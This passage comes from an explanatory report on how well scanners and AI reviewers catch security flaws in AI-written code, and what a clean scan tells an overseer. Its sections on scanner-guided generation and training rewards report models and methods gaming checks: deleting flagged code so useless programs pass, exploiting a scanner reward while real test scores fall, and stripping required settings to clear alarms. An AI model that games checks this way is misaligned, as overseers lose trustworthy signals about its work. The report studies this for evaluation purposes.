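Different labels may explain part of this gap. CWE-338 is a narrower form of CWE-330, and CWE-770 is a narrower form of CWE-400. Bandit reported both broader types elsewhere in the collection, so it may have rules for similar mistakes under different numbers. Missing authorization, which is also the flaw on the online shop's order page, is a clearer gap.

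Weak password hashing shows why a rule can be hard to write even when the flaw is in a single line:

```
def hash_password(password):
    return hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, or hash, which a website can store instead of a password. It works well for checking that a file hasn't changed, but it is a bad choice for passwords because it is fast, so a thief who steals the hashes can test guesses very quickly. Two users with the same password also get the same hash. Functions designed for passwords, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow and mix a random value, called a salt, into each hash. A rule that flagged every use of SHA-256 would raise many false alarms, so a scanner would have to detect that the text being hashed is a password.

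The 12.7% figure counts every confirmed flaw equally, though some are more serious than others. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that resource exhaustion and weak random numbers are among the easiest flaws to demonstrate and often do less damage than others. The model flagged many possible cases of code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, but confirmed none.

### Why 12.7% is a yield and not a prevalence

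The residual risk is the share of clean programs that are flawed. The 12.7% is the share of clean programs in which one particular procedure found a flaw and managed to exploit it, so it is a yield. The two are related in the same way as a true rate of flaws and a scanner's apparent rate. Let R be the residual risk, d the share of flawed clean programs in which the procedure confirms a flaw, and e the share of sound ones in which it wrongly confirms one. Then

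yield = R × d + (1 − R) × e

Nobody measured d or e, and the residual risk depends heavily on both:

| Flawed programs confirmed (d) | Sound programs wrongly confirmed (e) | Residual risk that gives a 12.7% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% |

The procedure probably missed many flaws. The model identified no possible flaws in 419 of the 654 clean programs, so those were not attacked. Some attacks may also have failed only because the container had no network or outside services.

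Some confirmations may also be wrong, because the same model proposed the flaws and judged the attacks. It confirmed all 29 of the random-number flaws it had flagged. Often it had to show only that the generator isn't designed for security, using the same clues that had led it to flag the flaw. Five runs of one model reduce random errors but not errors that the model makes every time. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a different model for each step or having people check a sample. No person checked the verdicts in their study.

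The number of attacks is also unclear. The paper counts 1,304 container runs, but five attempts on each of 394 suspected flaws would make 1,970. Unless the count omits some attempts, the model reached a verdict in at least a third of them without running anything.

Other research suggests that human checks matter. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (2026) reports that manual inspection found 71.5% of exploits written by language models to be invalid. That figure includes exploits that had already failed, so it isn't an error rate for confirmed flaws. The paper also warns that reported success rates can be seriously misleading and that current automatic checks have trouble detecting the problem.

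### Most of the programs were insecure by design

One dataset, RedCode, supplied 810 of the 1,355 programs and 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built it to test whether coding agents would refuse to run dangerous code. They wrote Python examples for 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive system file, and had language models produce variations. They discarded harmless variations and checked that the rest did harm when run.

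Nearly every RedCode program is therefore dangerous by design. If the base rate is 100%, the residual risk is also 100%, however good the scanner is. RedCode's yield mainly measures how much of a known danger the model could demonstrate. Scanners also mostly look for programs that an attacker can misuse. A script that deletes a system file is harmful in a different way, so a scanner that passes it hasn't necessarily failed.

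The RedCode programs also resemble each other, because Guo and colleagues kept 30 for each scenario. The 106 confirmed flaws are therefore weaker evidence than 106 unrelated flaws would be.

The other two datasets, with 545 programs in total, produced only 14 confirmed flaws. Twelve came from CyberNative, a collection of vulnerable code written by language models, and two came from SecurityEval, a set of security-related programming tasks that researchers put together by hand. The model flagged 37 possible flaws in the SecurityEval programs and confirmed 5% of them, compared with 34% for RedCode.

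The low figure for SecurityEval doesn't show that the programs that passed the scan were safe. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecurityEval's creators once had GitHub Copilot complete its tasks. CodeQL found the target weakness in 18% of the results, while people found it in 74%. That test used different programs and a different scanner, but it shows how many flaws a scanner can miss in code of this kind.

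Pourleyli and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound for the programs they tested but probably too high for code from ordinary programming tasks. Both can be true because the procedure overlooks flaws and the collection contains far more flaws than ordinary code does. The study shows that exploitable programs can pass two scanners, and it identifies some of the flaws involved. It can't show how much a clean scan lowers the risk, because that also requires the scanners' false alarm rate on sound programs, which the collection was not designed to include.

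### Security tests written in advance

In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) tested secure programs as well as insecure ones. They gave AI models 899 programming tasks. Each task came with executable security tests and with functional tests, which check that the program does its job, so no model had to judge the results.

Most of the tasks came from two public collections. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five languages, and Rahman and colleagues used 64 of them. Each task describes a function without mentioning security. The security test runs the function on an input chosen to trigger the weakness and checks, for example, whether the function finishes in time, stays within its own memory or damages a database.

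For every task, Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure solution that passes both tests and at least one insecure solution that works but fails the security test. These solutions show that the security test can distinguish secure code from insecure code, and that the task can be done without the flaw.

Peng and colleagues wanted tests that did not depend on how the code was written. To illustrate the problem, they describe a CodeQL rule that detects inadequate checks of web addresses by looking for a few ways of writing the check. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. They also reran the scanner behind CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark, on the 1,916 samples that the benchmark treats as vulnerable. The scanner flagged only 562, partly because many samples were incomplete fragments.

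The other collection, *SeCodePLT* (2024), supplied 819 of the 899 tasks, all in Python. It began with 153 handwritten Python examples, each with a vulnerable version, a fixed version and tests. Language models then produced variations, which were kept only if both versions worked and only the fixed one passed the security tests. The 819 tasks are therefore much less varied than 819 separately written tasks would be.

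Rahman and colleagues wrote the remaining 16 tasks themselves. One asks for a function that hashes passwords, and its security test requires two hashes of the same password to differ. The `hash_password` function above would fail because it uses no salt. The test accepts any function that adds a salt, so it needs no list of approved functions. But it would also accept a function that added a salt and still used SHA-256, which is too fast to protect passwords well.

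### Nearly as many alarms on secure programs

The main experiment covers 63,684 programs written by 12 models. Eleven are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each model answered every task up to six times. Across the whole study, which also included a few other models, 38,774 programs passed their functional tests, but 14,495 of these (37%) failed a security test.

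Rahman and colleagues then ran the scanners Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. They counted an alarm only if it named the weakness the task was designed to test, or a closely related one. The scanners raised a matching alarm on 15% of the insecure working programs and 12% of the secure ones.

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a program is flawed by only 1.25 (0.15/0.12), and a clean result multiplies them by 0.97 (0.85/0.88). In Firouzi and Ghafari's study of GPT-4o programs, an alarm from CodeQL roughly tripled the odds. Much of the difference may come from that study's looser scoring. Under a strict scoring rule, CodeQL and Semgrep each caught at most 13% of the flawed GPT-4o programs, close to the 15% here.

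As in the GPT-4o study, some of the alarms on "secure" programs may be correct. If so, the scanners' actual false alarm rate is below 12%.

The scanners were also little help in choosing between programs. Rahman and colleagues looked at tasks for which one of the open-weight models had written both secure and insecure working programs. Choosing the program with the fewest matching alarms gave a secure one 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. Alarms this uninformative would also be of little use as feedback to the model that wrote the code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* examines that kind of feedback.

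Rahman and colleagues' own method, SPLASH, has a language model review each program once for security and once for style. It looks for code that the model is much less likely to reproduce in the security review than in the style review. SPLASH chose a secure program 74% of the time.

### What a clean scan is worth for stronger models

The share of working programs that were insecure ranged from 24% to 60% for the open-weight models and was 21% for GPT-4.1-mini. It was lower for two more capable models, at 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models did only 80 of the tasks, the 64 from CWEval and the 16 that Rahman and colleagues wrote. At that sample size, a rate of 8% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

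Rahman and colleagues also tested two coding agents on the 80 tasks, and 31% and 34% of the agents' working programs were insecure. Both agents used small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and could take up to ten steps. The rates may therefore reflect the models more than the use of agents, and they are a poor guide to how often an agent built on Claude Opus 5 would write insecure programs.

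Take the 8% as the base rate and suppose that the scanners perform as they did in the main experiment. Out of 1,000 working programs, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Sound | 110 | 810 | 920 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

A clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw from 8% to about 7.7%, and an alarm raises it to about 10%. An overseer who investigated all 122 alarms would find 12 of the 80 flawed programs, compared with about 10 from investigating 122 programs picked at random.

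The 15% and 12% are pooled over all the models, most of which are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger model might avoid the flaws that scanners recognise but still introduce the ones they miss, which would make a clean scan even weaker evidence that code is secure. It might also write safe code in more standard ways, which would reduce false alarms. Rahman and colleagues don't report the scanners' results separately for the stronger models. On a random sample of 148 tasks, the scanners did slightly better, flagging 18% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones. With those rates and the same 8% base rate, a program that passed the scan would still have a 7.5% chance of being insecure.

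The base rate of insecure code among working programs may be higher. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on all 119 CWEval tasks, with 100 answers to each task. Of all GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, 13% worked but were insecure, so the insecure share of its working answers was at least 13%. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 28% of all answers worked but were insecure, or about 30% of working answers. The tasks have been public since early 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which could make the models look safer than they are.

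The next table applies the pooled scanner rates to each of these base rates:

| Base rate | Risk after a clean scan | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Rahman and colleagues) | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Santos de Moura and colleagues) | 12.6% | 15.7% |
| 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Santos de Moura and colleagues) | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| 37.4% (all working programs, Rahman and colleagues) | 36.6% | 42.8% |

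In every row, the risk depends far more on the model and task than on the scan. Rahman and colleagues found that the task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model accounted for 6%. An overseer comparing two agents therefore needs to give them the same tasks, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences between the tasks.

### The typical flaw is a missing check

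Rahman and colleagues say the typical flaw in these programs is something the model left out, such as a check on the input, a permission check or a salt. They argue that this is why scanners miss so much, but they don't count how many of the flaws are omissions.

Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same pattern when they read insecure answers. In log injection tasks, the programs wrote outside text into the log without removing line breaks. In tasks testing a similar weakness in web headers, the programs checked the header's type but left the line breaks in its value. Nearly every model failed most of the tasks for both weaknesses, although the secure version needs only one extra step.

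Santos de Moura and colleagues tested for log injection by running the programs instead of scanning them, and almost all of the models failed. Although the tasks were different from Veracode's, this supports Veracode's explanation that its pass rates for log injection were low because the models rarely clean the text. It also makes mistakes by Veracode's scanner a less likely cause.

A library can sometimes prevent the omission. Websites often give users a signed token that proves their identity, and a program checking the token should accept only the signature method it expects. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working Go programs for this task were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library will not read a token unless the code specifies the method, so nearly every model specified it.

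Asking the model to do the task again doesn't reliably produce a secure program. For 86% of the insecure working programs that Rahman and colleagues tested, all of the same model's other answers to the task at the same setting were insecure too. Most of these programs had at most two other answers to compare, so this doesn't show that a model would never get the task right. But an overseer can't assume that comparing several attempts will reveal a flaw.

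### Tests for requirements that the prompt never stated

One objection to these results is that some of the security tests enforce requirements that the prompt never stated. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that 98% of the tasks on CWE-770, the failure to limit resources, test a limit that the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose a task asks for a function that stores a user's comments, and the test fails it if it accepts more than 100. A model can't infer that limit from the prompt, and a scanner can't detect that it's missing. Such tasks raise the share of programs labelled insecure and lower the scanners' measured recall.

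The objection is weaker for other requirements. A programmer doesn't need to be told to protect a database query from SQL injection, and people who ask an agent for code often don't mention security. Peng and colleagues required each CWEval task either to involve a security-relevant operation or to say, for example, that a value comes from a user, so that a careful programmer could see the need for protection. The rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol include no SeCodePLT tasks, so the objection applies less to them than to the pooled 15% and 12%.

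SeCodePLT also has an optional reminder for each task that states the security requirement. SeCodePLT tested Cursor, a coding tool, on the 153 handwritten Python tasks with and without the reminder. On average, Cursor passed 53% of the executable security tests without it and 67% with it. Unstated requirements therefore explain some of the failures, but Cursor still failed about a third of the tests with the reminder.

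## Scanner results used to steer or score code generation

In most experiments so far, researchers scanned code whose author had never seen the scanner's output. The results may not carry over to models trained to avoid the scanner's warnings, or to coding agents that revise their code until the warnings stop.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues gave scanner alarms to three open-weight models that were writing Python, then measured the security of the resulting code without using the scanners. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the most capable, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

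### How the alarms reached the models

The researchers designed two methods that step in while the model is still writing. In the first, Steering, a control program runs Semgrep after each finished line. If Semgrep raises an alarm, the program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The second, Comment, writes the alarm into the code as a comment instead.

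They compared these with two older methods that revise finished code in rounds. FDSP shows the model a scanner's report and asks for several possible repairs. They ran it once with Bandit and once with Semgrep. PromSec uses Bandit only to score each version and decide when to stop, and never shows the model the report. They used Self-Refine as a control, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without a scanner.

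Two of the three benchmarks differ mainly in how often scanners raise alarms. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with functional tests and security tests. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that annotators revised each set of tests until a secure solution passed everything and an insecure one failed at least one security test. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and a language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each program works and whether it is secure. Two software engineers checked 50 of the security verdicts. They agreed with each other on only 33 programs, and GPT-5.1 gave the same answer on 28 of those, so the RiskyPy labels are less certain than test results.

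### Almost no alarms on one benchmark, too many on the other

Before any guidance, the researchers ran both scanners on the models' working programs. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Benchmark and model | Insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Insecure among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 5.6% | 8% | 88% |
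| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 5.3% | 6% | 81% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2% | 61% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 80.0% | 70% | 46% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 81.0% | 71% | 48% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86% | 27% |

On SecEvalPlus, programs with a clean scan were almost exactly as likely to contain a flaw as programs overall. The scanners found nothing for the model to fix in about 95% of the insecure programs, so their results could do little to guide it.

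The scanners had very high recall on RiskyPy, but they also flagged most of the secure programs. Their precision was 48% to 61%, barely above the 46% to 58% base rate of flaws, and an alarm multiplied the odds of a flaw by only 1.09 to 1.15. A clean result was more informative. For DeepSeek, it lowered the chance of a flaw from 45.5% to 27%, but only 22 of the model's 211 working programs passed the scan.

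The high recall comes largely from RiskyPy's choice of tasks. RiskyPy includes a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. This favours tasks whose usual solution contains something the scanners look for, such as a call to Python's standard XML parser. Other models tend to make the same call, whether or not an attacker could exploit it in their program, so the scanners flag secure and insecure solutions alike.

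As an extreme example of this effect, a scanner might flag every solution to half of all tasks and none to the rest, whether or not the code is flawed. Its recall and false alarm rate would both be about 50%. Keeping only the tasks it flags would raise both to 100%, although the scanner can't tell flawed code from sound code. Recall on tasks chosen this way therefore means little without the false alarm rate on the same tasks.

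Mistakes by GPT-5.1 could also have narrowed the gap between the two rates by mixing secure programs with insecure ones, so the alarms may have been somewhat more informative than they appear in the table.

### Far fewer alarms, but only a little more security

RiskyPy should be the best case for guidance, since nearly every program gives the scanner something to report. These are DeepSeek's results, as shares of all 73 tasks averaged over three runs:

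| Method | Works | Works and scans clean | Works and judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| Self-Refine (no scanner) | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% |
| Comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 8.2% | 44.7% |

Steering improved the results by 47 percentage points when the scanners judged them but by 12 when GPT-5.1 did, and 14% of the tasks no longer had a working program. Self-Refine did nearly as well without a scanner, so much of the gain may come from giving the model another pass at security. But Self-Refine produced 18 times as much text as the unguided model, while Steering produced less than twice as much. The alarms may be most useful for directing the model to the right line without generating much extra text.

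Across all three models, Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP significantly raised the share of working programs that scanned clean in all 12 comparisons. The share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two of them, both with DeepSeek, and the two Qwen models gained nothing in security.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B show what happens when a model revises its code until Semgrep is satisfied:

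| | Working programs | Of those, scanned clean | Of those, judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53 | 13 | 23 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 34 | 34 | 20 |

After the revisions, every working program passed both scanners, but 14 of the 34 (41%) were still insecure. Without guidance, 6 of the 13 that scanned clean were insecure (46%), so a clean scan was about as reliable as before. The insecure share of working programs fell from 57% to 41% because the number of insecure ones dropped from 30 to 14, while the number of secure ones dropped from 23 to 20.

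### When an alarm contradicts the task

The third benchmark, BaxBench, consists of tasks to write small web services, and its testers attack each service while it runs. Lunghi and colleagues used 84 of its Python tasks. The specification requires each service to accept connections from outside its container, because otherwise the testers can't reach it. A Semgrep rule flags this setting, which can expose a service by accident.

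Steering's prompt told the models to follow the advice only where it did not conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. For DeepSeek, the share of services that Semgrep flagged fell from 34% to 4%, and the share that testers broke into fell from 32% to 22%. These drops alone don't show that the services became more secure, because an attacker can't break into a service that nobody can reach. The share of services that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and resisted the attacks fell from 39% to 29%. Broken code can therefore score well on executable security tests as well as on scanners, unless someone also tests whether it works.

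Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms and leave their code intact, but the models usually changed the code in response. The researchers suggest filtering out alarms that contradict the specification before they reach the model.

How well guidance worked also depended on the repair. A model can satisfy the XML parsing rule just by swapping one library for a safer one. DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 30 of the 99 cases where this rule interrupted it, and broke the program in 2. Another rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek succeeded in 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

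Stronger models may therefore gain more from alarms than these results suggest. A coding agent could also run the project's tests after each repair and notice if it had broken something, which the models in this study could not do.

### Why code that does nothing passes a scan

Suppose an agent has to fix the online shop's order search, where the visitor's text goes straight into a database command. It could submit this:

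```
def find_orders(name):
    return []
```

The function always returns an empty list and never queries the database, so taint analysis finds no sink and raises no alarm. That result is correct, because the function has no SQL injection vulnerability, but the shop's search page no longer works. A scanner has no information about what the function was supposed to do, so deleting a feature removes an alarm as reliably as fixing the vulnerability. Code with a syntax error can also pass, because a scanner may report nothing about a file it can't parse.

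Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that several published methods for making models write secure code often produced useless code that scored well on security. They tested PromSec, SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on secure and insecure examples, while CodeGuard+ influences which piece of text the model writes next. Researchers had usually tested security on one set of tasks and function on another, so a method could score well on both while producing useless code on the security tasks. Dai and colleagues ran scanners and functional tests on the same programs, using more than 2,000 Python tasks.

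In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working function that created files but had a path traversal flaw. With CodeGuard+, the same model produced only the import lines and the function's header, which the scanners passed. The researchers read 183 cases in which a method had turned one of this model's working but flagged programs into one that passed the scanners but no longer worked. In 143 of them (78%), the method had removed the code that triggered the warning. PromSec, which revises code until Bandit reports no problems, did this in 58 of its 63 cases.

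On one set of tasks, the share of GPT-3.5's programs that passed Bandit rose from 75% to 85% with PromSec, but the share that passed all the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that both worked and passed all three of the study's scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

Even that combined score relies on scanners to identify secure code. CodeQL, the scanner that earlier evaluations mostly used, passed nearly every program in the study, with or without the methods, so it could hardly have shown a difference. Dai and colleagues also checked a small sample of programs by hand. Of the 42 programs in their table, 21 were flawed. CodeQL found 2 of the flawed programs, Bandit found 3, and a third scanner, Bearer, found 9.

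### From 98.5% secure to at most 13.3%

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on tasks from the collection that includes SecEvalPlus. It compared scanner results with tests that check function and security together.

| Method | Clean by CodeQL | Clean by Bandit | Did not run correctly | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
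| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

CodeQL passed nearly all of PromSec's programs, although 60% of them did not run correctly. Two thirds of the rest failed a test. The tests check whether a program does its job as well as whether it is secure, so a failure is not always a security flaw.

Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of programs that passed both scanners, a GPT-4o review and the tests. PromSec drops from 98.5% with CodeQL alone to 15.5% on this measure, and SafeCoder drops from 54.6% with a single scanner to 10.2%. The paper's text attributes the 54.6% to CodeQL, but its table attributes it to Bandit.

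The stricter results can't be right as described, because they are higher than the shares of programs that passed the tests alone. They would make sense if the calculation had left out the tests. SafeCoder's 10.2%, for example, nearly matches the 10.1% that GPT-4o alone judged secure. If the test results in the table are correct, at most 13.3% of PromSec's programs and 3.0% of SafeCoder's could have passed every check, so the real drop was larger.

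These low scores don't prove that the methods made the models worse, because the table doesn't show how the same models scored without the methods. SVEN ran on small, old models that solved at most 19% of a standard set of programming tasks even without it. Dai and colleagues compared models with and without the methods, and found that most of the methods lowered the share of programs that both worked and were clean.

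### Evidence that alarms help with repairs

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable result for using scanner warnings as feedback. The researchers collected 733 pieces of Python and JavaScript from public projects whose developers said that an AI tool, most often GitHub Copilot, had written the code. They scanned each piece with CodeQL and either Bandit or ESLint, a JavaScript scanner, and removed false alarms by hand. They then asked Copilot Chat, an assistant based on GPT-4, to repair the weaknesses in Copilot's code. It repaired 19.3% of them with its standard fix command and 55.5% when the request included the scanner's warning.

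The warnings clearly helped Copilot Chat find the problems the scanner had flagged. But Fu and colleagues judged each repair by scanning the revised code again, which can confirm that the flagged pattern is gone but not that the program is secure or still works. Copilot Chat also received only warnings that people had confirmed, whereas an agent connected directly to a scanner would receive false alarms too.

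A more recent experiment measured repairs independently of the scanner. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini solve the 119 CWEval tasks and revise its answers over five rounds with CodeQL's alarms as feedback. The share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure rose by 5.0 percentage points. The share that passed CWEval's hidden tests of function and security rose by 6.7 points, or eight tasks. The improvement was small but real, and CodeQL's results did not overstate it.

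CodeQL's alarms were also more informative on these tasks than the alarms in some other studies. In a separate check on CWEval programs, Le and colleagues measured a recall of 34% and a false alarm rate of 18%. An alarm therefore nearly doubled the odds of a flaw, whereas in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues an alarm raised the odds by a quarter.

The same paper introduces FALCON, which uses a language model to write attacks on the program and run them. Fixed rules then check the record of the run for signs of harm, and a language model judges the unclear cases. With FALCON's feedback, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%. Le and colleagues were testing their own system, and it has an advantage on this measure because the hidden tests, like FALCON, run the code.

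### Scanner results as a training reward

Developers can also use scanner results to train a model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, a formula gives each a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The scanner's accuracy matters much more here than in a few rounds of repair, because the model learns to write whatever earns a clean scan.

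*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) describes a small pilot that based 60% of the reward on how well the program ran and 40% on Bandit's results. The pilot tested four versions of a small model on 20 tasks each. Bandit flagged nothing in any of the 80 programs, but 51 were not valid Python and only one passed any functional tests. A program that didn't parse still received a reward of 0.4 out of 1. Because Bandit's results were the same for every program, they gave the model nothing to learn from.

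*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a safeguard against this problem. The reward comes from a trained reward model instead of a scanner, but either would rate an empty program as safe. The researchers therefore also rewarded programs for staying close in length and structure to what the code-generating model wrote before training.

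Le and colleagues compared rewards on larger sets of tasks. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 655 tasks. Half the reward came from functional tests and half from a security check, which differed between training runs. One of the rewards was REAL, from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), which combines a scanner's results with functional tests. The researchers then tested the models on 164 other tasks, using tests that were not part of the reward. The table gives the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

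| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Attacks on the running program (FALCON) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Average of the two | 57.3% | 70.9% |

When the smaller model was trained with the scanner reward, its reward kept rising but its score on the independent tests eventually fell. This happened even though functional tests supplied half of the reward.

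For both models, averaging the scanner's reward with FALCON's still gave better results than FALCON alone. Le and colleagues suggest that evidence from running the code limits how far the model can exploit the scanner's mistakes, while the scanner still provides useful guidance. Averaging REAL with a model trained to score code security without running the code gave slightly worse results (38.0% and 56.9%) than REAL alone.

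## AI models as security reviewers

An AI reviewer can detect a missing check without a rule for it. In the online shop, for example, it may find that another page compares a record's owner with the logged-in user, and infer that the order page should do the same.

This flexibility also makes a clean result harder to interpret. A scanner has a list of rules, so an overseer can see that it has no rule for missing permission checks and look for them another way. An AI reviewer has no such list, and what it looks for depends on the model, the wording of the request and how much of the program it reads. It may also report a flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

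### Early scores and bad labels

Researchers first tested language models as detectors on large collections of functions from real projects. To build a collection, they usually took a code change that fixed a vulnerability and labelled every function in it as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy up other code in the same change, so many of the labels were wrong. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier manual check of BigVul, a widely used collection, which found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. When they checked 50 functions from another collection, CodeXGLUE, the figure was 24%. BigVul's training data also contained copies of 12.7% of its vulnerable test functions, which can inflate a model's score.

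Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection of C and C++ functions called PrimeVul. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one that the fix changed, or if the official description of the CVE pointed to it. They removed copies, and they trained models on older code and tested them on newer code. The result has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 sound ones. These are the scores of StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

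| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Flaws missed when the false alarm rate is at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 97% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 90% |

Some of the fall in F1 could reflect PrimeVul's low base rate of about 3%, since precision drops when flaws are rare. But the measure in the last column doesn't depend on the base rate, and it also got much worse. Even after training on PrimeVul, a function that the model passed at that setting would still have a 2.4% chance of being flawed, compared with 2.7% before the check. The model's accuracy was 97.0%, slightly below the 97.3% that a program would score by labeling every function secure.

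Ding and colleagues also gave GPT-4 pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. Even when asked to reason step by step, it labelled both functions correctly in only 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It called both vulnerable in 54% of pairs. It flagged 67% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the fixed ones, so a flag raised the odds of a flaw by only about 7%. When it gave the two functions different labels, it was right 61% of the time, so it did slightly better than the comparison with guessing suggests.

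The models in this test are now obsolete, and they saw only one function at a time. Ding and colleagues point out that this restriction may make the task impossible, since another part of the program may already have checked the input.

### Claude Code and Codex on real web applications

By 2025, coding agents could search a whole project for security flaws by themselves. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of two such agents on 11 open-source Python web applications, with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. Claude Code used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, and Codex used OpenAI's o4-mini. The agents searched for six types of flaw, one at a time, and Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 reports by hand.

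| Type of flaw | Claude Code, correct reports | Codex, correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check of who owns a record | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Bypass of a login or permission check | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Server tricked into sending requests for an attacker | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
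| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| All | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates, but they measure precision. Semgrep could not measure recall because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contain.

The first row covers missing ownership checks, like the one on the shop's order page, and was Claude Code's most precise category. However, 10 of its 13 correct reports came from a single application, where it made no incorrect ones. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 reports were correct. The agent could clearly find missing ownership checks, but its precision on one project was a poor predictor of its precision on another.

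The instructions probably increased the number of false alarms. They told the agent that someone had already reported several flaws of the given type and asked it to find them all, even in applications that may have had none. A more neutral request might have produced fewer reports and higher precision.

Some of the false alarms were harmless, such as advice to use placeholders in a database query that was already safe. In several others, Claude Code tried to fix safe browser code by escaping text twice, which broke the page. An agent that applies its own review without running the application could introduce bugs this way.

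Semgrep sells scanners that follow data through a program, so it has an interest in concluding that agents do this poorly. The low scores for SQL injection and cross-site scripting support that conclusion for these models. But Semgrep gives no results for its own scanner on the same applications, so the test doesn't show that a scanner would have done better.

### Repeated runs give different results

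Semgrep also had Claude Code search three of the applications for missing ownership checks, running it three times on each with identical instructions. In one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Semgrep suggests that the agent loses different details each time it summarises a large codebase to fit its limited working memory.

Running the review several times can make up for some of this. If a reviewer has a probability q of reporting a certain flaw in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs reports it is

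1 − (1 − q)^k

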